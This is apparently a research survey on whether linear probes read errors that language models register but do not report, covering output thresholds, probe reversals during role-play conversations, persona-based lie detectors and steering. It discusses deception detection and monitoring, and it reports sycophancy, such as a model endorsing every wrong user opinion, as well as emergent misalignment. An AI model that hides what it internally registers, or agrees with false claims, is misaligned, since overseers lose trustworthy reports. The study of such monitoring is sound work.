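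The exception was CREAK, a set of true and false claims. GPT-J classified 50.4% of them correctly and the probe 71.0%. A model that gave nearly every claim the same label would also score about 50% on a balanced set, and accuracy alone can't show whether its output probabilities still ranked true claims above false ones.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B on 1,200 prompts. Each prompt lists some premises, offers a candidate conclusion, and asks whether it follows, YES or NO. The 600 valid conclusions come from 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. The 600 faulty conclusions each differ from a valid one by a single change in meaning, which in 527 cases reverses a negation. The model answered YES to every prompt, so its accuracy was 50%.

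A linear probe at layer 18 separated valid from faulty conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 proof structures at a time and tested it on the remaining one, so it could not succeed by memorising a structure. The AUROC was no higher than 0.60 through layer 4 and levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 by layer 16. This late rise suggests that the network computes something about the conclusion rather than copying its words. In contrast, the errors that Goel and colleagues planted in arithmetic were mostly detectable after one layer.

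But the probe may have detected odd sentences as well as bad logic. A probe trained on the conclusions alone still reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for a matching probe that also had the premises. About 69% of the improvement over the chance level of 0.5 therefore did not require the premises (0.317 / 0.462). Negations were especially easy to detect from the conclusion alone, with an AUROC of 0.933.

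The best evidence that the model uses the premises comes from faulty conclusions that swap the roles of two things but keep the same words and stay grammatical. For these conclusions, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

### The output margin and its threshold

On these problems, the output margin is

m = score(YES) − score(NO) = u · h(L)

Here h(L) is the last vector after rescaling, and u is the difference between the output matrix's weights for YES and for NO. The margin m is therefore a linear readout like a probe, except that its direction comes from the model's own training. If the model must choose between the two words, it answers YES when m is above zero.

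Villuri and colleagues found that this margin, with no extra training, ranked valid conclusions above faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.887. The margin was above zero on all 1,200 prompts, so the model gave the same answer every time, whether the conclusion was valid or faulty.

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, has names for the two quantities involved. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formula for estimating sensitivity from yes-or-no answers:

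d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For Qwen3-0.6B, the hit rate is the share of valid conclusions it accepts and the false-alarm rate is the share of faulty ones it accepts. Both are 1, and z(1) is infinite, so its answers reveal nothing about its sensitivity. The margins do, and they put d′ at 1.72.

If the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, d′ determines both the AUROC and the best accuracy that a single threshold can achieve. The difference between a random valid score and a random faulty one has a mean of 1.72 and a standard deviation of √2. The best threshold lies halfway between the groups, 0.86 standard deviations from each average. With Φ as the normal distribution function,

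AUROC = Φ(1.72 / √2) = Φ(1.216) ≈ 0.888

best accuracy = Φ(1.72 / 2) = Φ(0.86) ≈ 80.5%

These values are close to the reported AUROC of 0.887 and to the 81.0% accuracy the researchers got by fitting one threshold and testing it on new proof structures.

The model's own threshold, a margin of zero, is far from the halfway point. Villuri and colleagues report that the average margin is 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The average for faulty conclusions is therefore 4.6 − 0.86 = 3.74 standard deviations above zero, and about 0.009% of them would fall below zero. Out of 600 faulty conclusions, the expected number of NO answers is 0.06. If the 4.6 is measured in standard deviations of all the margins together, which are more spread out than the margins within each group, the expected number is even lower.

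The fitted threshold was 2.93, so the model's bias towards YES corresponds to odds of about 19 to 1. Subtracting 2.93 from every margin leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the answers informative.

The margin's AUROC is 0.387 above chance and the probe's is 0.464 above chance, so the margin achieves about 83% of the probe's gain. However, the corrected margin was wrong on 19.0% of the trials and the probe on only 10.2%, so reading the activations still removed nearly half of the errors.

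### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for a model whose answers are no better than chance:

| Explanation | Probe | Output margin | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High AUROC | High AUROC | A different threshold |
| Concealment | High AUROC | AUROC near 0.5 | Access to the activations |
| Absence | Low AUROC | Low AUROC | Nothing a linear probe can find |

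Qwen3-0.6B mainly shows miscalibration on the logic problems, with some concealment. It fits the working definition of registering an error without reporting it, but this isn't an override, because the model is biased towards YES whether the conclusion is valid or faulty.

A fourth possibility is that the margin can rank the two groups in the wrong order. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 for one order of the options. Reversing its sign would give 0.97, so the output still distinguished the groups almost perfectly, but changing the threshold could not make the answers right. Experiments on sycophancy often use letters as answers, so a mistake about which letter means what could look like agreement with a false claim.

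*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) argues from such reversals that a misplaced threshold cannot be the whole explanation. The clearest cases involve negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In two base models, which had no training as assistants, probes separated true from false statements perfectly. The models' own preference for "True" over "False" had a d′ of 0.80 in OLMo 2 7B (AUROC about 0.71) and −0.88 in Apertus 1.5 8B (AUROC about 0.27). Training on example dialogues raised d′ to 3.36 and 4.54, respectively.

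Laubrock takes the perfect probe scores as evidence that the base models combine the fact with the negation and then fail to use the result. But every statement in this set is negated, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the city and country match and labelling the matches false, even if the model did not process "not" at all. A probe trained on ordinary statements ranked the negated ones in the wrong order in both base models, as one would expect if the models mainly represented whether the city and country match. Apertus may therefore have answered wrongly because it ignored the negation and never computed a correct verdict.

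### Moving the threshold without changing the ranking

If a misplaced threshold explains the wrong answers, accuracy should vary with the threshold from prompt to prompt, while the ranking stays much the same. Villuri and colleagues tested this with five models, three phrasings of the question, several pairs of answer words and both orders of the options. In the 90 combinations that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations.

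Some of this is true by construction, because the sign of the margin determines the answer. Within each model, the AUROC varied only an eighth to a half as much as accuracy, which is more informative.

Worked examples in the prompt also moved the threshold. With four examples, Qwen3-0.6B's average margin dropped from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81.9%. The AUROC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The researchers conclude that the examples mostly recentred the margin. The rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79, but any two scores that separate the groups this well would correlate at roughly 0.4 even if they had nothing else in common. The examples therefore probably also changed how the model judged many individual conclusions.

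Qwen3-0.6B reached 90.2% accuracy when it wrote out its reasoning first. No threshold on the original margin could match that accuracy, so writing out the reasoning evidently adds computation as well as moving the threshold.

Dong and colleagues found that the threshold varies separately from sensitivity in a different task. They asked 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters whether using a particular tool would help in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. Most of the models with a reliable estimate answered YES too rarely, so a bias towards YES is not universal. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had biases in opposite directions. Further training shifted the threshold in four models without significantly changing their sensitivity.

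### What changes with scale

In the larger Qwen3 models, the bias towards YES disappears and the margin nearly catches up with the probe on the logic problems:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
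| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one in free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Villuri and colleagues credit their fitted threshold with the rise from 84.8% to 94.2%, but forcing the model to choose between the two words gives 94.3% without any fitting. On these problems, moving the threshold helped only the smallest of the three models.

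Both AUROCs are close to 1 by 4 billion parameters, so the small gap between them partly reflects how easy the task has become. The 4-billion-parameter model's mistakes are more informative. It answered 82 trials incorrectly, and the probe gave the right verdict on 52 of them (63.4%). But the probe was also wrong on about 60 trials overall, including about 30 that the model got right. Any second judge that makes different mistakes would correct some of the model's, so the model did not necessarily compute the right verdict and discard it on those 52 trials.

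Training on human preferences did not create the bias toward answering YES, because the base version of Qwen3-0.6B already answered YES nearly every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero and an AUROC of 0.91. The base 4-billion-parameter model had almost no bias. Preference training may have strengthened the bias in the small model, but the researchers could not separate that effect from the change in prompt format.

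### A task without implausible answers

A model can recognise many faulty conclusions in the logic problems by their wording, so Villuri and colleagues built a second task that rules this out. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, such as three units left and two up, and the candidate answer states where it ends up. Each false answer is the correct end point of another path. A probe that was given only the candidate answer scored 0.500.

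Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which the researchers classify as absence. With 1,600 trials, 0.581 is probably better than chance, but far too weak to count as a verdict.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin's advantage over chance was only about 43% of the probe's (0.087 / 0.204), compared with 83% on the logic problems. This result weakens the paper's broader claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the output. Perhaps a sense that a sentence is odd reaches the output more easily than the result of a calculation does, but the two tasks also differ in other ways.

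The threshold explanation fits the larger Qwen3-1.7B better. The model's accuracy on the grid task was 52.5%, and its margin had an AUROC of 0.799. Fitting a single threshold raised its accuracy to 70.9%, and the wording of the candidates can't account for that gain.

### When the model writes its own answer

Orgad and colleagues probed answers that the models had written themselves. Villuri and colleagues argue that probing such answers can't establish hidden knowledge without further controls. They had models write their own conclusions to the logic problems, then compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete.

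When keyword matching decided which conclusions were correct, the text classifier scored 0.870 on new problems and the probe 0.856. When two stronger language models did the grading, the text classifier scored much higher than the probe for the 4-billion-parameter model, with 0.947 against 0.818 under the strict standard. The models being graded often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so many of the errors were visible in the text.

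It is less clear that this explains the earlier results, because a wrong answer to a trivia question is usually a complete, well-formed name whose length reveals little. A misplaced threshold cannot explain them either, since adding a constant to every score would change neither the AUROCs of Orgad and colleagues nor the K of Gekhman and colleagues. By the same reasoning, the gap Gekhman and colleagues found would count as partial concealment, unless the probe's training explains it.

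### Harder tasks and larger models

The shrinking gap in Qwen3 might suggest that probes add little in large models. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested models of 20 and 30 billion parameters on programs the models had written. Each model had to say whether a program was correct, and the study compared the probability of "Yes" with a probe at the same token. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether the program passed its tests.

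| Model | Tested on | Probe | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Same programming language | 0.878 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Different language | 0.790 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Same programming language | 0.859 | 0.696 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Different language | 0.693 | 0.691 |

The probe's lead of 0.12 to 0.16 is larger than any gap Villuri and colleagues found on their logic problems, so it does not simply disappear with scale. But the lead mostly vanished when the programming language changed, as it did for Orgad and colleagues when the task changed. The probe may have learned cues specific to one language, or the models may represent errors differently in each language.

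All these scores largely detect how difficult the problem is. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, in a language the probe had not seen in training, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that probes can succeed without private knowledge. On standard tests, probes on a model's own activations and probes on a different model's activations were about equally good at predicting whether the first model's answers would be correct.

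On multiple-choice questions, the gap between the accuracy of probes and the accuracy of the model's answers depends heavily on the subject. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) measured this gap for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. It was at most 3.4 percentage points on three groups of MMLU subjects, but about 20 points on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions.

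The gap between the probes and the model's own answers was largest, at 29.3 points, for Llama on questions about age stereotypes. About half of the questions in that benchmark can't be answered from the information given, so the right choice is "undetermined". Llama chose it 13% to 27% of the time, and the probes 38% to 51%. That looks like a bias against one option, which is the multiple-choice equivalent of a misplaced threshold. Park and colleagues instead attribute the gap to a misalignment between the directions that encode the correct answer and those that encode the model's choice. Adding a constant to the score for "undetermined" would show how much of the gap is a simple bias.

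### Neutral questions and users with opinions

Villuri and colleagues tested only synthetic English problems, neutral questions, and models of up to 8 billion parameters. A user's opinion could act like the bias they found, which raises the score for "yes" by about the same amount whether the claim is true or false. The output would then still rank true claims above false ones. The opinion could instead change the ranking, which would be expected if it prevents the model from forming the correct answer.

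Qwen3-8B, which endorsed every wrong opinion in Pandey's experiments, would be a good model to test. If its margin for "yes" were consistently smaller when the user was wrong, a monitor could detect the error without access to the activations.

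## How a conversation can reverse what a probe reads

A monitor for hidden errors works only if its signal means the same thing in every prompt. Most experiments on sycophancy use short prompts, often a single question, but a user can press a false claim for many turns. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a probe that separated true answers from false ones on plain questions. After some conversations, the probe scored false answers about the topic under discussion higher than true ones.

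### The factuality direction and its margin

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B. The researchers had a language model write yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting whether the answer was "yes" or "no".

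The researchers presented each question to Gemma twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and saved the residual stream at the answer token. Because they supplied the answers, they got activations for both the true and the false one, regardless of which Gemma would have given.

Some questions were generic, covering basic science or the model's identity, and others concerned the topic of a particular conversation. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q before conversion to a probability, the margin is

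margin = sum over questions of [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

Suppose the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 on the question about sound, where "No" is right. That question adds 5 to the margin. If the right answer to a second question scores 1 and the wrong one scores 2, that question adds −1, and the margin is 4. The margin can therefore be positive even when the probe scores the wrong answer higher on some questions. If the margin is negative, false answers score higher on average.

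Like AUROC, the margin ignores a shift that lowers every score equally, which Lampinen and colleagues saw to some extent in one conversation.

### Opposite day

The first test was a scripted exchange in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The exchange then includes two examples, and in one the model claims that the Earth is larger than the Sun. Gemma's accuracy on other general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

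The probe, fitted only on plain prompts, separated true from false answers much less clearly after the announcement. After the examples, it scored false answers higher than true ones. A direction fitted to questions about ethics reversed in the same way. Both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

This probe, like one fitted only on allies in Jayabahu's experiment, may have learned to detect the expected answer instead of the true one. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and kept labeling answers by whether they were factually correct. The expected answer was mostly right in half the data and mostly wrong in the rest, so it was no longer a useful cue.

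The new direction separated true from false answers under both prompts, so Gemma's activations evidently still distinguished right answers from wrong ones while it was giving wrong answers. This fits the definition of registering an error without reporting it, although Gemma was following an instruction to answer falsely and the probe had been trained on that prompt.

### Consciousness and chakras

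The researchers then used the improved direction on two longer conversations. One was part of a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. The other was a role-play in which the model explains the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions describe as energy centres in the body, and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers replayed both as though it had produced the assistant's side.

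In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the topic went from positive to negative. Gemma's own answers changed too:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
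| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

On the topic questions, the probe and Gemma's answers were both wrong, so the probe didn't reveal a correct verdict behind those answers. The improved probe did stay correct on opposite day.

The chakra result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because a question such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) has no agreed answer, and the labels count a denial as factual. The percentages are also consistent with very small question sets, perhaps only 22 on consciousness and 18 on chakras. The generic readings may be slightly less stable than they appear, because the researchers chose the probe's layer partly by how well it classified generic questions in these same conversations.

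Probing a different layer would not have solved the problem. The factuality signal became reliable around layers 24 to 26, which the researchers describe as about a third of the way through the model, and the reversal was present from there through the later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion one, so experiments on the smallest models could miss it.

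Steering also became unreliable. The researchers found a direction at the token before the answer that pushed Gemma towards "yes" on a plain prompt. The same push moved Gemma towards "no" after the chakra conversation, but still worked roughly as intended after the consciousness conversation. This direction comes from a different position than the factuality direction that the probe reads, so the result does not show whether Gemma uses the factuality direction.

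### Playing a part or changing its verdict

Several variations suggest that the role assigned to the model matters. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the reading repeatedly shifted depending on which side the model was playing. A conversation that Gemma produced itself had about the same effect as a replayed one. Stories had much less effect. The readings barely moved after the user asked for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations.

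The researchers also extended the chakra conversation with a turn in which the user reveals that it was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions moved back towards the correct side but did not become positive. Surprisingly, the margin on generic questions fell, even though Gemma's answers to them hardly changed and 94.8% were still correct.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these shifts as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge. Quick reversals fit that view, but they don't establish what the activations represent during the role-play. Suppose a user has argued for twenty turns that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a probe now scores the claim as true. The model may no longer register the error in that conversation, or it may register the error in some other way while the probe's direction now tracks what fits the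 role. The probe would give the same score in both cases.

A reversal large enough to make the margin clearly negative, as with the below-chance scores in Jayabahu's experiment, shows that the activations still separate the two groups of answers, but not which group the model treats as true.

Fitting a new probe after the conversation would not settle the question either. Gemma answered every chakra question wrongly while in the role, so the labels "false" and "what the role would say" apply to the same answers. A new probe could separate the answers perfectly by detecting the role's opinions. A better test would mix claims the role gets wrong with claims it gets right, including false claims it would reject.

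In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false statements that the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether", with false statements on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. Role-play raised the probe's scores for the first group relative to the second. But the scores for the believed falsehoods did not reach the range of scores for true statements, whether the role was set up with a description or with examples.

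Fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the probe scores of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. The researchers also tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated topics. In the Llama version, the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

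These results make it less likely that role-play always reverses a truth direction, but they don't contradict the chakra result. A prompt to play Darwin is openly a performance, like the science-fiction stories, whereas the chakra conversation builds up a role over several turns. Sturgeon and colleagues also placed the statements in the user's turn, not the model's, although they report similar results after moving the statements.

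A truth direction should be somewhat sensitive to context. "The ball is red" should score differently after "Every ball in the box is red" than after "No ball in the box is red." Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that probes respond to supporting and contradicting sentences, but often also to context that should make no difference. When they moved a premise's representation along the direction, the conclusion's position on it also changed. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how a model draws conclusions from context, and the model may partly be treating a long conversation as evidence.

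The signal can persist when the prompt contains a false statement. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a refinement of the logit lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers. In an unmodified Qwen3-8B, these words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In a version trained to accept whatever facts its prompt supplied, they appeared about as weakly for false facts as for true ones. However, the unmodified model was not playing a role, and no user argued with it.

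### What would make an internal state a belief

The problem of interpreting a reversed probe is part of a broader objection that the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann raise in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifiers for a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. The classifiers were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to between 53% and 60%.

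More varied training data might fix a probe's errors on negated statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it can't rule out every property the probe could track instead of truth. Probe studies in general face the trouble Marks and Tegmark had in separating "true" from "commonly believed", because researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled.

Even an accurate probe might not read the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who relies on an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. By reversing every tip, the forecaster makes accurate predictions, but the uncle neither believes them nor trades on them. A new probe fitted to the chakra questions could likewise learn to give low scores to whatever the role accepts, in which case its accuracy would not show that the model registers those claims as false.

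They therefore adopt three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed for internal representations. The state must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the state must be capable of being wrong. The last condition allows for a model that has come to represent a false claim as true, so a reversed reading could still reflect a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann do not argue that language models lack beliefs. They say that keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text, and that whether models do so is an empirical question.

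In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four standards, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** a statement and its negation get opposite values, and rewording makes no difference.
- **Uniformity:** one method of decoding works across subjects.
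- **Use:** the model relies on the state in producing its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction whose sign flips from one subject to another as a different method of decoding, so it fails their uniformity standard. Gemma's factuality direction would fail in this way if, after the chakra conversation, true answers lay at one end for physics and at the other for chakras. If Gemma had instead come to represent the chakra claims as true, the direction would have kept its meaning and the model would be wrong about chakras. Applying the standard does not show which of these happened. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be within a conversation, since a model can legitimately learn from what it reads.

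Whether the model uses the information the probe reads also remains untested. Lampinen and colleagues recorded activations at the answer token, after the answer was fixed, so those activations could not have influenced it.

### Better training data as a reply

Probe builders can argue that many of these failures come from poor training data. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* with 15 personas that reject established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected a true answer from the ordinary assistant and a false one from the persona, then placed both after the same persona prompt so that the prompt could not reveal which answer was true.

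In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction that the false answer followed. For example, the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and its scripted answer was either "(13)" or "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training data for the probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
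| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts stated under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Simple facts plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The researchers designed the last probe themselves. They added training questions that came with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and based the labels on the facts rather than the instruction. Averaged over the personas, the probe scored at least 0.900 in all three models tested, including Gemma 3 27B, which Lampinen and colleagues used.

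This is good evidence that a probe can keep working during role-play, but it doesn't show what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say, so a probe can succeed without detecting anything the model uses while in the persona. The true and false answers also differ in style. On the moon landing, the true answer cites "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus", while the false one begins "It's obvious that the government faked" it. The probe never trained on such sentences, but part of its score could still come from sensitivity to the assistant's usual tone. A text-only baseline would help measure that.

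The remedy also closely resembles the opposite-day training that failed to prevent a reversal in the chakra conversation. However, von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, and the two studies also differ in the form of the answers and the token they probe. Applying their probe to the chakra conversation would show whether better training data is enough to prevent the reversal.

### Disagreement without a role

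In the chakra script, the assistant itself makes the strange claims turn after turn, whereas in an ordinary factual dispute, such as one with a user who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the user may be the only one making the false claim, at least until the model gives in. The model also never defends the right answer under pressure in these scripts, so they can't show whether the user's repetition alone would reverse a reading or whether the model must also agree.

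The single-prompt results suggest that a wrong opinion can influence a model's answer before the model has formed it, but they don't show whether the effect builds up over many turns. Researchers could test this by replaying the same argument about Australia's capital twice, with the assistant insisting on Canberra in one version and giving in halfway through the other. If a probe's reading reversed only when the assistant gave in, the model's own words would be the likelier cause. To check that the probe still tracked truth, researchers could include false claims about Australia that neither the user nor the assistant had endorsed.

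## Turning a detected error into a correct answer

Detecting an error with a probe, however reliably, does not change the model's answer; correcting it takes a separate step. When Goel and colleagues asked models to recheck their work, no answers changed. Bertolazzi and colleagues corrected many errors by editing activations, and Villuri and colleagues did the same by moving a threshold.

Steering has since corrected many errors in tasks where the answer is one word from a short list, but few in a task where the model writes free text. Some models also act on an internal signal without intervention, though in the most detailed test the model flagged only about a third of its wrong answers.

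### Questions that have no answer

A model that registers a question as unanswerable could decline to answer it. An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used 3,369 questions, of which about 1,030 had no answer because they were, for example, hypothetical, contradictory or about the future. A linear probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups), but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

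The model also declined to answer 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%), so its refusals did not track answerability at all. Among the unanswerable questions, those it answered lay slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the probe's scale than those it declined. If the signal controlled refusals, the declined questions should lie further towards that end.

The probe's task may have been easier than it seems. The answerable questions came from existing quiz collections, while the dataset's creators supplied the unanswerable ones, so the two groups may differ in style. Answering a hypothetical or subjective question is also not always a mistake. The experiment did not test whether steering activations along the answerability direction would make the model decline more often.

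### Missed hazards in medical messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested steering on a task where missed errors could harm patients. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model had to say in its own words whether anyone needed to act. Scored by keywords, it detected 65 of the hazards (45%) and raised a false alarm on 40 of the 256 harmless cases. A linear probe at layer 23 separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

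The probe's accuracy was 96% and the model's was 70%, a gap of 26 percentage points. Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 points between the model's internal knowledge and its output, but they subtract a detection rate from an AUROC, and the two measure different things.

Much of the probe's success could also come from differences in who wrote the text. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that labelled every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless would be right on 320 of 400 cases, or 80%, with an AUROC of 0.83, and would beat the model without using any medical information. The probe's AUROC was already 0.964 at the lowest layer, which fits this explanation better than gradual detection of the hazard by the model.

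#### Four ways to intervene

Basu and colleagues tried four kinds of intervention. One used a second model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. The other three used Qwen. One of these raised the features of a sparse autoencoder that were most associated with hazards. The other two added a direction to the last token's activation, at layer 22 or layer 23:

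direction = mean activation of detected hazards − mean activation of missed hazards

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer-22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
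| Qwen: layer-23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: layer-23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In Steerling, switching off the hazard concepts worked better than any other change made to them, but random concepts did about as well. The hazard concepts were barely active to begin with, so the model probably relies on other information.

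The autoencoder edit may never have reached the rest of the computation. Replacing a layer's activations with an imperfect reconstruction would normally change at least a few borderline replies, even with random features, but this edit changed none. Basu and colleagues think instead that later layers compensated for the change.

The strongest push along the layer-23 direction worked best, raising detected hazards from 65 to 80 of 144. But the comparison counts only hazards, and a direction that made Qwen recommend urgent care for everyone would also correct many misses and lose few detections. The result therefore means little without the number of new false alarms. Basu and colleagues also computed the direction from the same cases they tested it on. They had no random control at strength 10, though at strength 5 a random direction did more harm than good.

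Another problem is that the keyword count missed replies such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", because the list contained phrases like "call your doctor". With a refined list, Qwen's detection rate was 73% and the number of undetected hazards fell from 79 to 39, so about half of the "missed" hazards had probably been detected. Basu and colleagues argue that the flaw affects steered and unsteered replies equally. But it also affects the direction, which may partly encode the difference between two ways of phrasing the same advice.

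The study shows that these particular interventions achieved little. It does not show that Qwen registered each hazard and failed to act on it. The researchers steered along a direction at layer 23 that had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases, and they did not test steering along the latter.

### Bindings held but not used

A cleaner test needs errors that a computer can score and a probe that can't succeed by predicting the model's answer. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) describes such a test. Each prompt lists eight pairs, such as "farmer: paint" and "pilot: sing", followed by 64 random tokens and a request such as "The task for farmer is:". A program draws new pairs for each prompt, so the model can't have learned the answer in training. If the model replies "sing", it may no longer represent the pairing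 of farmer and paint, or it may still represent the pairing but fail to use it.

The researchers trained probes to read the right task from the last token in 16 models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. They split each run of 600 trials into three parts, for fitting the probe, choosing the layer and testing. They then measured the probe's accuracy only on test trials that the model got wrong:

accuracy on failures = wrong trials on which the probe is right / all wrong trials

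Measuring only the cases the model gets wrong avoids a problem that affected several probes of answers given under pressure. A probe that had only learned to predict the model's upcoming answer would score zero, because that answer is always wrong in these cases.

Fourteen models made enough errors to measure. On average across these models, the probe recovered the right task in 32% of the errors, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight listed tasks. Results ranged from about the guessing rate to 65% in OPT-1.3B.

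In a control, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each of the eight entities in turn. The probe's prediction changed with the entity in question, and its accuracy averaged about 50%, so it was not just predicting the last task in the list. But the control appears to include questions the model answered correctly, and on those the probe could be reading the model's answer.

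A correct probe reading also does not show that the model settled on the right task and then discarded it. "Paint" may have come a close second in the model's own scores, and a slightly different readout would then sometimes put it first. Comparing the probe with the model's second choice would show how much of the information was already in the output.

#### Finding the failures

A probe's confidence was no better than the model's own at predicting errors, since the probe can be confident and right when the model is wrong. Disagreement was more useful. Ravulapalli and colleagues scored each trial by

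score = probe's confidence × (+1 if probe and model agree, −1 if they disagree)

If the probe is 80% confident in "paint" and the model also answers "paint", the score is 0.8. If the model answers "sing" instead, the score is −0.8. In separating right answers from wrong ones, this score had an AUROC 0.079 higher than the model's confidence and 0.025 higher than entropy, which requires no probe. The gap with entropy is small enough that it could be chance.

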